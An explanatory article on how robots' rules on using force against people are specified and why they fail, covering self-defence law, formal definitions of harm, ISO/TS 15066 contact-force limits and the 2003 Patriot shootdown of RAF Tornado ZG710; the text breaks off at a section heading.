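# Robot self-defence and force modules: how rules on harming people are specified and why they fail

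## Force modules and the ways a rule on harming people can be written

A force module is the part of a machine's software and hardware that decides on, carries out or limits physical force against people or objects. Some force modules make force less likely, such as the controller that halts a factory arm when it bumps into a worker, while others apply it, such as the software that aims and fires a ship's gun at an incoming missile. All of them contain a rule about when a machine may hurt someone, which somebody had to write in a form a computer can evaluate.

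A small laboratory prototype has most of the parts in plain view. Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach*, describe a desktop robot arm that rejects people who come too close. An ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to the person's hand ten times a second. Software turns each reading into a score, which the researchers call momentary dislike and which rises as the hand comes nearer, and adds it to a running total that fades with time: *s*(*t*) = *n*(*t*) + *c*·*s*(*t*−1), where *n* is the new score and *c* is a number between 0 and 1. When the total crosses a threshold, the arm withdraws, pushes the hand away or makes a striking motion, depending on a personality setting. (The researchers add that the contact must not cause pain.)

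Nothing in this loop represents danger. With *c* at 0.7, a friend's hand held 30 centimetres away scores 0.25 per reading, and the total crosses the friend's threshold of 0.75 after seven readings, or 0.7 seconds. An acquaintance's hand at the same distance scores 0.56 per reading, but the total levels off at 1.85, below the acquaintance's threshold of 2.0, so the arm never pushes or strikes. The arm shoves the friend because the researchers wanted it to show displeasure the way people do, more freely among friends. An operator chooses the label "friend" or "acquaintance" beforehand. This design is reasonable for a robot with a personality, but as a rule on force it shows that the measured quantity can have little to do with any reason for using force.

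### What the force is for

A force module can serve four purposes: protecting the machine, protecting a person, guarding a place and carrying out a mission. A delivery robot that gives a vandal an electric shock protects the machine. A care robot that steps between a patient and an attacker protects a person. A gun that fires at whoever crosses a fence guards a place. Carrying out a mission can involve force even when there is no attacker, as when a police robot breaks down a door to achieve an aim its operators chose.

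Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, offer a notation that helps distinguish the first three. They describe any act of defence as a triple of threat, protector and protectee. A person who fights off a mugger is (human, human, self). The paper studies (robot, human, self), as when a pedestrian at night lashes out at a robot that has been rolling quietly behind him. When the robot is the protector, the triples are (human, robot, self), (human, robot, other) and (human, robot, property). The word "self" is misleading in the first of these, because Zhu and colleagues treat a robot as property with no right of self-preservation, so a robot that defends itself is defending its owner's property.

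Real machines protect people and equipment at the same time. A single burst from a ship's gun protects the ship, the gun itself and several hundred sailors. A designer may justify a force module by the people it protects, then leave it running when only the hardware is at risk. Using force to protect only hardware is a different case legally and, most people would think, morally.

### Where the module sits

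The same rule has different effects depending on where it sits in the control software. A module can propose force, as in the arm with the dislike score, where it generates a push that other software may or may not carry out. It can veto force by approving or rejecting a proposed action, as does the ethical governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed machines. It can also override the other software by replacing the commanded motion with its own, as can many safety filters, which change or block a motion that would break a stated safety condition.

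A module that can only veto actions will never start a fight, but the robot does nothing whenever the module blocks an action, and doing nothing can be the worst choice available. A module that can override the planner can act in time when the planner is wrong or slow, but it can also produce a motion that no other part of the system has checked.

A care robot might have a planner, a governor and a contact limiter near the motors. If the planner proposes dragging an attacker off a patient and the governor approves, the limiter still overrides them by cutting the torque when the grip exceeds its limit, although its rule contains nothing about attackers or patients.

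### Four forms of rule

Designers have four main ways to write the rule itself. The figures in the first two examples are invented for illustration.

- A numerical limit: "Stop the arm when contact force exceeds 100 newtons."
- A threat category with engagement criteria: "Label an object a missile if it descends faster than 600 metres per second at more than 50 degrees, and fire if its path ends inside the defended zone."
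- Ranked logical constraints: "Do not injure a person; obey orders unless that would injure a person; preserve the machine unless either rule forbids it."
- Ordinary language: "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense."

The main advantage of a numerical limit is that an inspector can test it with an instrument, but it doesn't account for who is touching whom or why. A threat category comes closer to including a reason for using force. Its weakness is the labelling step, because the rule treats an aircraft that meets the criteria for a missile as a missile. Ranked constraints settle conflicts between rules by their order, provided that somebody has defined "injure" in terms the software can compute.

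A rule written in ordinary language covers situations that nobody listed in advance, but the model that reads it has to interpret it. The example above comes from *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to improve rules for robots. An automatic procedure in that work revised the rule repeatedly, and by the fifth amendment it had identified self-defence as a loophole for hurting people. The new version forbids self-defence that poses any risk of harm to a human. Almost any physical contact poses some risk, so this is close to a ban on self-defence. The amended text also includes an instruction to minimise overall harm, and it is unclear how a robot should apply both instructions when one person is attacking another.

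### Self-defence law as a specification

The Model Penal Code's *Use of Force in Self-Protection*, a template for American state statutes, makes force justifiable when a person believes it "immediately necessary" to protect himself against another's unlawful force "on the present occasion". Lawyers usually divide such wording into tests of reasonable belief, imminence, necessity and proportionality. These tests were written for people, so a designer who uses them for a machine is reasoning by analogy.

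The Code's section uses only the word "believes", while New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Use of force in self-protection* (2024) uses "reasonably believes". Zhu and colleagues explain that a person who acts on limited information may be justified even if the threat turns out to be imaginary, and that a history of abuse, or a threat uttered a moment earlier, can make a fear reasonable even if an outsider would not share it. Under Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Use of force in self-protection*, courts have told jurors to consider the situation from the defendant's position and also to consider what a reasonably prudent person would have believed. A camera and a classifier can report a 0.9 probability that an object is a knife, but the image does not determine how much probability is enough, which background facts count, or whose point of view applies.

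Imminence means that the harm is happening or about to happen. Zhu and colleagues take it to exclude both pre-emptive force and force after the danger has passed. Under the looser standard in the commentary to the Hawaii statute, the harm need not be "imminent" in the old common-law sense, and a person may act without waiting for the assailant to load his gun or call for reinforcements. A robot that uses a distance sensor to judge imminence by time to contact would miss a man standing still while he loads a gun, because his closing speed is zero and the computed time is infinite. It would also wrongly flag a commuter running towards it to catch a train.

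Necessity depends on what would have happened with less force, or none. Under the Model Penal Code, a person may not use deadly force if he knows he can avoid it "with complete safety" by retreating. He need not retreat from his home, or usually from his workplace, unless he started the fight. Zhu and colleagues note that most American states impose no duty to retreat. A sensor records only what did happen, so judging whether a shout would have been enough requires a prediction about another person's mind.

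Proportionality ties the defender's force to the threat. A jury instruction from New Jersey Courts rules out force "significantly greater than" the unlawful force threatened, and under the Model Penal Code deadly force is available only against death, serious bodily harm, kidnapping or forced sexual intercourse. The Hawaii commentary disclaims any "precise equation". The statute that the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals quoted in one opinion packs the whole test into a clause: force is justified "when and to the degree" the person reasonably believes it immediately necessary. A robot can measure its own grip in newtons. The force it must match lies in the future, and the same number of newtons means one thing through an open palm and another through the point of a blade. (In the law of war, proportionality is a different test, under which expected civilian harm must not be excessive against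 the military advantage.)

The word "unlawful" is also hard for a robot to apply, because lawful and unlawful force can look much the same to a depth camera. The New Jersey instruction defines unlawful force partly by the absence of consent, but two people grappling on the floor may be a robber and his victim or a pair of judo students. Similarly, a man pinning another to the pavement may be a police officer making an arrest.

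### Why "do no harm" needs a baseline

One short rule against harming people does not avoid these difficulties. Suppose a man lunges at a woman with a knife and a robot knocks his arm aside, leaving him bruised and her unhurt. Whether the robot harmed anyone depends on what the outcome is compared with.

In 2022, two groups of researchers tried to define harm precisely enough for software. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the actual outcome with the outcome of a chosen default action. The harm is the expected value of max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual)), where *U* is the person's utility, a number for how well off she ends up. The expectation is taken over what the default action would have led to, given what was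 observed. The benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped.

A robot can stop a man from stabbing a woman by knocking his arm aside, which would bruise him. We can assign invented utilities of 1 for no injury, 0.9 for a bruise and 0.2 for a stab wound, and treat doing nothing as the default. Intervening then harms the man by 0.1 and benefits the woman by 0.8. Richens and colleagues have the machine maximise utility minus λ times harm, where λ is its aversion to causing harm. Their definition of harm covers one person, but if we simply add the two people up, intervening scores 1.9 − 0.1λ and doing nothing scores 1.2, so the robot intervenes only if λ is below 7. In a drug-dosing illustration, the researchers tried values of 0, 10 and 100 and thought a relatively large one right for medicine, but even at 10 this robot would not stop the stabbing.

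If the default is instead "protect the woman", standing still harms her by 0.8, and knocking the arm aside harms nobody, because it is the default. Richens and colleagues vary the default in the same way in medical cases. A passer-by with no duty of care who fails to treat a patient has not harmed him, while a doctor who ignores a guideline requiring treatment has. They give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard the freedom to choose it as a strength. For a robot, the choice depends on whether it is a passer-by or a bodyguard, which it cannot determine from sensor data because the role depends on contracts and expectations.

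*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default utility, a level of well-being the person can expect. An action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused the worse outcome. If both people in the knife case can expect to go unhurt, the robot harms the man by intervening and the woman by doing nothing. If the man, as the attacker, can expect no better than a bruise, the robot does not harm him by bruising him.

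In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to measuring harm against a default of doing nothing. They consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest; another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. Richens and colleagues measure harm against no treatment, by which the milder drug harms nobody and the harsher one harms 10% of patients. Measured against the best available alternative, with a cure as the default, the figures are 16% and 20%. Both methods favour the milder drug, but with the do-nothing default, a hospital that treats no one also harms no one. By the same measure, a robot that let the woman bleed would not harm her.

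Whether a harm counts as strict also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, while its standard procedure allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him, less badly than the collision would have. If the only options were the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since the alternative was worse for him. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he could have swerved clear, the harm was strict. In the knife case the harm is strict even with two options, because the bruised man would have been fine if the robot had stayed put, and the worse outcome it prevented would have happened to someone else.

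Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some acts as harmful when they are not. In their example, an officer declines to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had attempted the rescue. The soldier would have died either way, but the officer's inaction still counts as harm under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, because their test for causation allows one to imagine the rescue while assuming that the second sharpshooter still does not fire. The example is contrived, but a robot's maker could be similarly accused of harm when the robot does not attempt a rescue that was never possible.

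Neither definition itself accounts for the man having started the attack. Suppose the robot can stop him only by killing him, which gives him a utility of 0. If both people have a default utility of 1, the total harm is 1.0 if the robot intervenes and 0.8 if it doesn't, so the robot does nothing. Under the Model Penal Code, the woman herself could use deadly force if she believed it necessary to prevent serious bodily harm. A designer can change the robot's choice by lowering the attacker's default, but then the designer has already made the moral judgement in setting the default, and the arithmetic adds nothing to it. *Quantifying Harm* also suggests a penalty for concentrating too much harm on an identified group, which may be a single person. That penalty would protect the attacker as much as a bystander unless someone excluded him from it.

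### Asimov's laws and the people who write the rules

Isaac Asimov introduced the best-known rule on harm in a 1942 story, as the first of his Three Laws of Robotics. The ranked example given earlier follows the order of these laws. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the knife attack, the robot breaks this law whatever it does, and the ranking doesn't help because both requirements are in the same law. In 1985 Asimov put a "zeroth" law about humanity above the others, but this doesn't help the woman either. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes both versions among its robot constitutions, which are lists of behavioural rules in ordinary language for the AI model that plans a robot's actions.

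*Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard objection to Asimov's laws. The group met in 2010 at a retreat run by two British research councils and put its principles online in 2011. It wrote that Asimov's laws "simply don't work in practice" because a robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm, and people get confused about what orders mean. Its more important objection was that the laws give duties to robots as if robots were people, when any law should apply to the humans who design and use them. The group therefore wrote five rules for those humans. One bars robots designed solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security, and another makes humans the responsible agents.

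This places responsibility on whoever sets the defaults and thresholds, but it gives designers no guidance on which ones to choose. The group was specific about self-defence. It deleted a draft phrase that had secured the right of manufacturers and owners to build "self-defence" into a robot, for example taser shocks against thieves. Its members acknowledged that the deletion went further than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without reasonable excuse. Their commentary rules out arming a robot to protect itself but does not mention robots that use force to protect somebody else.

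## Contact-force limits for robots that work beside people

Committees of engineers have already set a threshold for harm from factory robots. An industrial robot arm that works at the same bench as a person will sometimes bump into them. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) introduced in 2016, lists the maximum contact force allowed on each region of the body. The limit is 140 newtons on the chest, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and 65 newtons on the face.

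*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the four ways the specification lets people and robots share a space. The robot can stop while a person is present, a person can guide it by hand, or it can adjust its speed to the distance between them. Under the fourth method, power and force limiting, the moving robot may touch people, on purpose or by accident, as long as the contact stays below the limits.

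Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots in workplaces, adopted these limits unchanged in its Annex M. But under the revision, assessors can approve only an application as collaborative, meaning a particular arm with a particular tool doing a particular job. Manufacturers had sold certain light, rounded arms as "collaborative robots", which encouraged buyers to think they were safe in any use.

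The limits depend on how long the contact lasts as well as on the body part. The specification distinguishes sustained contact, such as an arm pinning a hand to a table, from a blow that lasts less than half a second and from which the person can recoil. Tissue tolerates short loads better, so the limits for a brief blow are twice as high, except on the skull, forehead and face. The limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons.

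Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found a common case that the definitions in *ISO/TS 15066* do not settle. Many modern arms retract as soon as they sense a collision. If such an arm traps a hand against a table and immediately springs back, the sustained limit of 140 newtons seems to apply because the hand could not recoil, but the limit of 280 newtons also seems to apply because the contact was short. Two competent assessors could therefore approve different speeds for the same machine.

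### Whose pain the limits record

The limits are based on the onset of pain. Zanella and colleagues consider this cautious because pressure starts to hurt before it injures. *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes the main study of these thresholds, which the University of Mainz completed for DGUV in 2014. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body. Of these people, 57 were men and 40 were metal workers.

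DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes tests in which a jig held each person still while a machine pressed a small, square plunger with rounded edges against the skin. The force rose almost linearly, and the person pressed a button when it began to hurt. Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the chewing muscle, half of them reported pain by 15 newtons and nine in ten by 26 newtons. On the pad of the index finger, the figures were 58 and 102 newtons. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds than the others, while age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 bruises, which supports the idea that pain comes before injury.

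These results fit poorly with the force limits in ISO/TS 15066, which permits 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the hands and fingers. In both areas, nine in ten of the Mainz subjects had reported pain well below the limit. The small plunger may explain part of the gap, since a robot's padded elbow would spread the same force over more skin. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) offer a simpler explanation in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*. They say the existing limits came from a survey of older literature and nobody had verified them on human subjects. Zanella and colleagues instead trace the limits to the Mainz study and earlier German recommendations. Perhaps the pressure limits come from the Mainz data and the force limits from the older literature.

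Behrens and Zimmermann worked out replacement limits from newer tests, which struck more than 100 people with a pendulum or pinched them with a plunger. They also wanted to replace the specification's figures for the stiffness of the body, which came from the same literature survey as the original limits. They warned that combining new limits with the old stiffness figures would produce wrong test results and could put workers at risk. Annex M nevertheless kept the original limits.

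The Mainz study included no children, people over 66 or people who were ill, and DGUV cautions that the results do not readily transfer to sick people. This matters less in factories, because ISO 10218-2 does not cover places that the public or non-working adults can enter (ISO, 2025). It is a bigger problem if the designer of a care robot uses the chest limit because no better one is available. A robot that lifts patients also presses on them for minutes at a time, and Zanella and colleagues note that limits based on collisions do not account for the strain of prolonged or repeated contact.

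### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

An arm cannot obey a force limit by waiting for a sensor to report too much force, because by then the blow has landed. The specification therefore includes a model that converts the permitted force into a top speed, which the arm must respect before it touches anyone. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the flesh. It uses these quantities:

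- *F* is the greatest permitted force, in newtons.
- *k* is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
- *v* is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, in metres per second.
- *m*_H is the effective mass of the body part in kilograms, which means the share of the person's mass that takes part in the collision.
- *m*_R is the effective mass of the robot, also in kilograms.
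- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the other two: 1/μ = 1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R.

When the robot strikes, it slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. The flesh is then most compressed and the force is at its peak, so the peak doesn't depend on whether the arm bounces off afterwards. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed as *m*_R*v*/(*m*_R + *m*_H). At that speed, the two masses have ½μ*v*² less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The spring has absorbed that energy, and under force *F* it stores *F*²/(2*k*). Therefore *F*²/(2*k*) = ½μ*v*², which gives *v* = *F*/√(μ*k*).

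The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as *m*_R = *M*/2 + *m*_L, where *M* is the mass of all the moving parts and *m*_L is the payload, including the tool and whatever it is holding.

An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram gripper (figures invented for illustration) has an *m*_R of 10 kilograms. For a brief blow to the chest, *F* is 280 newtons, and the table that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce from the specification gives *k* as 25,000 newtons per metre and *m*_H as 40 kilograms. The reduced mass is then 8 kilograms, and the top speed is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second, roughly half of walking pace. Because *v* is the speed of approach, a person who walks into the arm at a normal pace exceeds the limit even if the arm is stationary.

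The top speed depends heavily on the body part and on whether the person can recoil. A trapped body part cannot move away, so it behaves as if *m*_H were infinite, and μ equals *m*_R. The table below gives top speeds for the same 10-kilogram effective mass, using the brief-blow limit for a person who can recoil and the sustained limit for one who is trapped.

| Body part | Free to recoil (m/s) | Trapped (m/s) |
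|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Chest | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Hands and fingers | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Lower legs | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The hand has the highest speed limit when it is free, because it weighs little and the robot arm knocks it aside. Over a workbench, where hands usually are and can be trapped, the limit falls by almost nine-tenths. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for lowering the permitted force on a trapped body part but leaving the part's ordinary mass in the formula, as if it could still move. For the hand, that gives a limit of 0.68 metres per second instead of 0.16.

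Most factory robots cannot detect which part of a person they are about to hit, so a careful installer has to assume it will be the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this assumption would slow the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm common in research. If the person might also be trapped, the arm would have to stay at about 0.10 metres per second. It could move more than ten times faster if it could detect that it would touch only a torso or an arm and that the person was free to recoil.

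Kirschner and colleagues checked the formula against four commercial arms, using an instrument that imitates the stiffness of a body part and records the force. They tested the case of a trapped hand, with a permitted force of 280 newtons. With the hand's ordinary mass, the formula allowed speeds of about 1.25 metres per second or more. The team did not run that test because they expected the force to exceed the 500 newtons that the instrument could withstand. With an infinite mass, the formula allowed speeds of about 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, but the measured peaks still ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. At the same speed, one arm produced 427 newtons close to its base and 292 further out. For a person's back, the formula usually slowed the arms more than necessary. The team concluded that nobody should use the formula to estimate impacts on the hand, and recommended maps of measured forces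 for each robot instead.

### How a new load or tool undoes an approval

Suppose an inspector approves the arm in the example at 0.63 metres per second, and the factory later has it carry parts that weigh 8 kilograms more. The effective mass rises from 10 to 18 kilograms, the reduced mass rises to 12.4 kilograms, and the maximum speed allowed for contact with the chest falls to about 0.50 metres per second. If nobody changes the program, the arm keeps moving at the approved 0.63 metres per second, and the model predicts a force of about 349 newtons, a quarter above the limit.

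The correction depends on the body part. The same 8 kilograms lower the limit for a free hand only from 1.36 to 1.34 metres per second, because the hand's small mass dominates the sum. An assessor therefore has to repeat the calculation for each body part the arm could reach.

Zanella and colleagues describe safety filters, software that keeps the arm's speed or energy within a limit, in some cases with a mathematical guarantee. But the filter calculates that limit with the same formula, and somebody has to supply the masses. If the effective mass is still set to 10 kilograms, the filter will enforce the wrong limit. Even with the correct payload, the formula leaves some error because *M*/2 is a crude estimate. For the Franka arm, the formula gives an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms, while Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kilograms from the arm's actual posture. That error is on the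 safe side, but Zanella and colleagues point out that in other postures the formula can give too low a mass and so allow too high a speed.

The alternative is to measure again after every change. Kirschner and colleagues took about 0.87 hours to set a safe speed for one contact point and one body part. At that rate, three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, during which the robot produces nothing. They judged that this makes such robots uneconomical in workplaces that change often, even though being able to use them there was one of the main reasons for buying them. The lost time also gives a factory a motive to decide that a new gripper is too small a change to test.

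A tool can make an arm more dangerous without adding any weight. If somebody replaces the gripper with a knife of the same mass, the numbers in the formula don't change, so neither does the permitted speed. But pressure is force divided by area, and 2 centimetres of an edge that is a tenth of a millimetre wide (again, invented figures) have an area of only 0.02 square centimetres. A force of 280 newtons on that edge produces 14,000 newtons per square centimetre. Even 10 newtons, far below any force limit in the specification, would produce 500 newtons per square centimetre, while half of the Mainz subjects reported fingertip pain by 185. The model also fails because a blade cuts flesh instead of compressing it like a spring.

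The specification limits force for contact with blunt surfaces and pressure for contact with "semi-sharp" ones, such as a rounded corner, and it does not allow sharp contact at all, according to a summary by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute. The installer therefore has to cover a knife's blade or keep people away from it, and the same applies when a blunt gripper picks up sheet metal with a sharp edge. In both cases safety depends on somebody noticing the edge, because a force sensor in the arm would not register it until the arm had touched someone.

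### When stopping makes the machine fall

An operator can nearly always make a fixed robot arm safer by cutting its power. Brakes then lock the joints and hold the arm in place, although a person it has trapped may stay trapped. A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright, so the same emergency stop makes it fall, which can injure someone nearby.

Suppose a robot 1.5 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms topples from upright. These figures are invented, and this rough calculation simplifies the robot to a stiff, uniform rod. When it has leaned 30 degrees, its top is level with a standing adult's chest and moving at about 2.4 metres per second. The effective mass at the top is a third of the total, or 20 kilograms. With these numbers, the spring contact model gives a force of about 1,400 newtons, five times the limit for a blow to the chest. The model is unreliable at such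 forces, but the robot would clearly exceed the limit.

Every way of stopping a legged robot has a drawback. If it stays powered and keeps balancing, people nearby depend on control software whose failure may have caused the stop. If it kneels or sits down before the power goes off, it needs time and space, and its legs move as it does so. If the power goes off at once, the robot falls on whoever is beside it. The contact-force limit can cause a similar conflict even without an emergency, because a robot leaning on someone may have to push harder for a moment to regain its balance, and a force limiter would prevent that.

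Existing standards do not fully cover industrial robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps in the proposal for a new standard: ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not apply to industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it was a committee draft under review by national bodies, so manufacturers did not yet have a finished standard to meet. A second part will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls, as well as any robot outside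 industrial workplaces, such as a humanoid in a home.

A committee setting contact limits for falling robots would need to know how hard the robots hit people. Two recent sets of tests instead measured the force on the robot itself. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, a 2026 work on protective padding, researchers wrapped humanoid joints in pressure-sensitive film and dropped them from a height of 1 metre, with and without the padding. They chose film because many pad-type sensors take only 50 to 250 readings a second, too few to reliably capture force peaks that last less than a millisecond. Anyone who measures a humanoid's impact on a person will face the same difficulty.

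*SafeFall* (2025) presents a controller that learned to fall with less damage. In more than 5,000 falls, starting at speeds of up to 4 metres per second, it reduced the peak force between the robot's body and the ground by 68.3%, compared with a controller that kept trying to walk. The robot often pulled in its legs to lower its pelvis, and it swung out an arm to absorb energy and shield its head and hands. These movements protect the robot and may also soften the blow to anyone underneath. But the outstretched arm could hit a person standing next to the robot, and the force on the ground doesn't measure how hard that blow would be.

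## Patriot batteries and the aircraft shot down in self-defence in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. Their crews used a threat category, which allowed them to fire at an object if its speed, height and path matched the classification criteria for a missile. A crew has to make this judgement while the object is still approaching, whereas the installer of a factory arm can work out a safe speed before anyone comes near it.

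Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based air-defence system, and Raytheon is its prime contractor. A battery consists of a radar, a staffed control station and several launchers. Its computers calculate the altitude, speed and path of each object the radar tracks, classify the object, and show operators a symbol for that classification. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Such a missile endangers the radar and the people working near it, and a hit would also leave the troops the battery protects without its protection.

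### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of an RAF board of inquiry into the loss of the second aircraft. ZG710 had just begun its descent, at the published speed and height for returning flights, when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the crew. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the first "missile" label and the impact.

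Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the shootdown. A battery sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. Coalition aircraft used two versions, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the system before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. There were procedures for flying home with a failed IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

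Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery, so it could not use that mode to identify the aircraft. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although a power failure in the aircraft might have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications suite was also still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had little idea what else was in the sky. The Cove points out that the other Tornado had a working IFF. A crew who knew that two aircraft were flying home together would have had good reason to doubt the symbol. The people who planned the return route had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

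The crew had followed its rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may use force, as junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament when he released the board's findings. Self-defence law similarly allows for a person's reasonable mistake. The board faulted the rules, which were "not robust enough" to stop a crew from labelling a friendly aircraft as a missile and then shooting it down in self-defence.

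The Patriot system labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide. Each additional type of missile widens the range of speeds, heights and angles that count as hostile, and by 2003 that range included a Tornado coming in to land. The broad criteria presumably seemed cautious because the same software could then protect a battery in any war. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

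The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training taught them to recognise generic threats but gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board believed that if this crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### Why most "missile" labels can be wrong

Even when a classifier is accurate, most of its "missile" labels can be wrong if missiles are rare. Suppose a battery tracks 20,000 objects, of which 100 are anti-radiation missiles and 19,900 are friendly aircraft. Suppose also that the classification criteria correctly match 95% of the missiles and wrongly match 1% of the aircraft. (All of these figures are illustrative.) The computer then labels 95 missiles and 199 aircraft as missiles, so only 95 of the 294 "missile" labels, or about 32%, are right.

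An operator told that the system catches 95% of missiles and misjudges only 1% of aircraft could easily assume that a label is almost certainly correct. The table shows how three changes to the example affect the result.

| Change to the example | Missiles labelled | Aircraft labelled | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| Tighter criteria (90% detection, 0.1% false alarms) | 90 | 20 | 82% |
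| Original criteria, plus an IFF query that 95% of aircraft answer | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| Original criteria, plus an IFF query that 50% of aircraft answer | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The RAF board wanted tighter criteria. Here they remove nine-tenths of the false labels, but they also let 10 missiles through instead of 5, which puts the people beside the radar in greater danger.

The last two rows show how much depends on IFF. An object's failure to answer a query is good evidence that it is a missile only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer, and in Iraq they did not. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Repeating the query does not help much either, because a transponder with no power cannot answer. According to The Cove, the battery queried ZG710 a second time before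 firing.

The real proportion of friendly aircraft was much higher than in the example. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If we keep the example's invented error rates and treat each sortie as one track, Patriot would correctly label 8 or 9 missiles and mislabel 410 friendly aircraft tracks as missiles, so only about 2% of its missile labels would be right.

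Patriot did better than that, shooting down only two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. Even so, two of its 11 engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board noted that, with 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected eventually.

### A pilot who fired on a Patriot radar

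One or two days after the Tornado was lost (accounts differ), a Patriot radar near Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, at the source of the signal and destroyed the radar dish. The soldiers were unhurt. Another airman said of the damaged battery, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." But Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, reports that the Air Force called the attack an accident because the pilot had not known that the radar was American.

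This could have happened without either machine malfunctioning. A battery has to track an object closely to identify it, but to a pilot, a radar lock may be the last warning before a missile arrives. The pilot therefore saw the battery's tracking as a threat and responded with a HARM, the kind of weapon that Patriot's self-defence rules covered. If the crew had detected the HARM and fired at it, their "missile" label would have been correct and both sides could have claimed self-defence.

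Each side's caution could also have made the other more dangerous. Lambeth describes pilots who released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, or turned sharply when a Patriot locked on to them. These reactions make sense if the radar is hostile, but an aircraft that suddenly changes course and height probably looks to the battery less like one flying home on a published route. And once a friendly pilot has fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot, other crews have more reason to believe their system the next time it labels something as one. It is not known whether either effect contributed to a later incident, but testing the battery and the aircraft separately would not reveal them.

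### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

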